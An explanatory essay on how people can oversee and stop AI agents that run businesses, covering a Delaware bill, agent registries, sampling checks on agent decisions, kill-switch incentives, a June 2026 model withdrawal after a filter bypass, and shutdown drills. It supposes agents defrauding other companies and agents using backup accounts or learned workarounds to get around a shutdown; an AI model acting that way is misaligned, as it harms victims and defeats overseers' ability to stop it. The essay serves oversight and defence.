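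The Delaware General Assembly's June draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), needs the votes of three-fifths of all members in each house to pass. Nobody had introduced the bill as of November 19 (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). The bill would exempt many of the records that companies submit from the state's freedom of information law, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether officials ever used their power to suspend. In October, James Comer, the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

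Werbach (2026) proposes in *Agents, Inc* that the agents themselves be registered, at one of three levels. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, so that its actions can be legally attributed to it. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status with some protection from liability, to encourage registration. For full registration, somebody must also post a bond and accept a set procedure for resolving disputes. Werbach expects the records to make insurance for agents possible, so that the system could sustain itself without government mandates.

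An insurer or bond issuer could supervise agents better than many sponsors could, because it would lose money if an agent did harm and could compare thousands of agents. But a voluntary registry will mostly attract people who want their agents to be accountable, because a fraudster gains little from limited liability if victims can't find the agent's owner.

### Checking 24,000 decisions a day

A sponsor with every legal power still has to know what the agents are doing. Even if only 600 of each agent's daily actions involve a real decision, such as what to charge a client, the web-design firm's 40 agents make 24,000 decisions a day. Reviewing each one for a minute would take 400 hours.

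The sponsor could check a random sample instead. An hour a day is enough for 60 decisions, or one in 400. If one agent malfunctions so badly that all 600 of its decisions are wrong, the first day's sample has a 78% chance of including at least one. If the agent makes ten fraudulent decisions a day among hundreds of good ones, the chance is about 2.5% a day, and the sponsor would need four weeks of sampling for an even chance of catching one. The sponsor would do better to spend the hour on the riskiest decisions, such as payments to new recipients.

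These odds assume that the sponsor recognizes a bad decision. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) gives reason to doubt this. Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and compared them with research on how people perform in that role. People often defer to an algorithm when it is wrong, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. Green concludes that most people can't do what the policies expect. The policies may even cause harm, because officials feel safer adopting a flawed algorithm if a human is nominally in charge.

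Green studied tools that mostly advise an official on one case at a time. Supervising 40 agents is harder, so sponsors will probably do worse. Green would require agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. A business could run a simple test of this by planting 20 false invoices among those a sponsor reviews in a month and counting how many the sponsor catches. A sponsor who catches only three needs better tools or fewer agents.

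### Blame without control

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. That person protects the system and the company that built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, although federal investigators also faulted its safety procedures. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever the car drove itself. The driver could have braked and deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a machine that seldom needed intervention, and people do that kind of job badly.

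A sponsor might have no way to shut down accounts that the agents opened on their own. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) considers a rule that would register every agent to a human who is legally accountable for all its actions, and notes that this raises problems of law and incentives. One likely problem is that careful people would refuse to be sponsors. Businesses could then pay someone with no savings to do it, much as some companies now hire nominee directors who sign whatever they are given. Every agent would then have a registered human sponsor with no control over it.

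Some people may be responsible for agents they have never heard of. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organizations have agents in use without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They argue that directors ought to know, and that no responsible director could approve an agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. That standard is reasonable for directors, who can order an inventory and pay for monitoring. For a junior employee who became a sponsor by default, liability should depend more on what they could have done. For example, an employee who failed to act on an alert for a week should be liable for that week's harm unless they never received the alert.

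### Whether people use a switch they have

The riders who passed Steven McCluskey on the Boston-area escalator in February 2026 could have pressed the stop button without anyone's permission. According to a newspaper account that Perez cites, two of them pulled at him briefly before moving on, and the first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Perez also cites a study of security footage in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. So people often help, but they may not think of a button they have never used.

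Pilots have far more training, but they also rarely stop when the rules require it. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and climb away (a "go-around") if the aircraft is still unstable below a certain height, for example because it is too fast. The Flight Safety Foundation found in a 2017 report that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches. They land in the other 97%, nearly always safely, and so learn that ignoring the rule usually works. A go-around also takes time and fuel and carries some risk.

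Some of those landings were probably reasonable, since many pilots think the rule is too strict. Sponsors might also start to ignore a stopping rule for agents if most of the stops it required proved unnecessary.

People are even more reluctant to stop agents when stopping would lose them money. Michael Vermeer of RAND told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even in simple cases where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts a company's operations and weakens its competitive position. Suppose the web-design firm's sponsor sees signs that the agents may be defrauding other companies of $20,000 a day. Stopping for a day to investigate would cost the firm $400 in sales. If the sponsor would have to repay all the losses, stopping makes financial sense whenever the chance of fraud is above 2%. If victims could recover only a tenth of their losses,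 that threshold rises to 20%. In that case, a sponsor who cares only about money would leave the agents running when the chance is between 2% and 20%, even though stopping would be better for everyone taken together.

### The model withdrawal of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier. It was the same model as Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use, but with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The US government had learned of a way around those filters.

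Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, but it objected to the order. It argued that the way around the filters was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process "grounded in technical facts". The government never published the order or stated its legal basis.

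The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the method. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the order.

The withdrawal shows that a stop can work within hours when one company runs the model and obeys the law. It is consistent with Vermeer, because the company that stood to lose revenue opposed the stop, and the officials who ordered it had no revenue at stake. An outside authority can order a stop when a sponsor is reluctant to, but it may also stop too much, since other people bear most of the resulting harm.

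The order was also easier to give because few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been public for three days, and other models were available. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for five years would be much harder to give.

### How dependence makes stopping harder

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. Governments and businesses serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over more of this work, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Competition pushes each business and government to hand over more, since those that hold back fall behind. People would keep their formal rights but find them increasingly hard to use, because using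 them would mean giving up services they could no longer provide for themselves.

The argument describes a possible trend over many years, and there is little evidence yet of how fast it is happening. People still own the companies and elect the governments, and AI could help them watch both more closely. But the mechanism is easy to see in the web-design firm. In the first month, its sponsor could build pages by hand if the agents stopped. Three years later, the sponsor may not know how the clients' shops work, and the clients may have dismissed the staff who did.

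When clients depend on the firm, even a careful sponsor who weighs everyone's interests equally may decide not to stop the agents. Suppose that a day's shutdown would now cost the clients $10,000 in lost sales and the firm $400. If fraud would cost $20,000 a day, stopping the agents is worthwhile only if the chance of fraud is above 52%, compared with 2% when only the firm's sales were at stake. The sponsor would therefore be right to leave the agents running even if there were a 50% chance that they were stealing.

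Rehearsing a shutdown can reduce the losses from a real one. If the sponsor stopped the agents for one afternoon every quarter, the firm would lose less than $400 a year, about 0.3% of its revenue. The sponsor would find out which jobs fail first and whether anyone can still do them. Netflix has long run a program that shuts off its own servers at random during working hours, so that its engineers build services that keep working when servers fail. To stay revocable, a firm should have people or simpler software take over during a drill, because if the agents learn to keep the business running through it, the firm will become harder to stop.

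Some tools let administrators rehearse a shutdown without interrupting any agents. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* warns that running agents may fail when an administrator disables their identities. It recommends first running the blocking policy in "report-only" mode, which shows what the block would affect without enforcing it. Microsoft advises this even during an incident, when the extra step could delay the response. A company that has run this test beforehand can skip it in an emergency.

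Governments may soon make it more urgent for organizations to prepare for an AI shutdown. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, argues that organizations need a plan for one and lists three bills on controlling or shutting down AI that members of Congress introduced between July and September.

Substitute suppliers help too, as long as the sponsor or the clients control them. If another company could take over the clients' shops within a day and cut their losses from $10,000 to $1,000, the sponsor in the example could justify a stop at a 7% chance of fraud. The sponsor should keep any backup accounts in a human's name and their passwords where no agent can read them, so that the agents can't use the accounts to get around a shutdown. The clients should have their own copies of their websites, so that they can leave without the agents' help.
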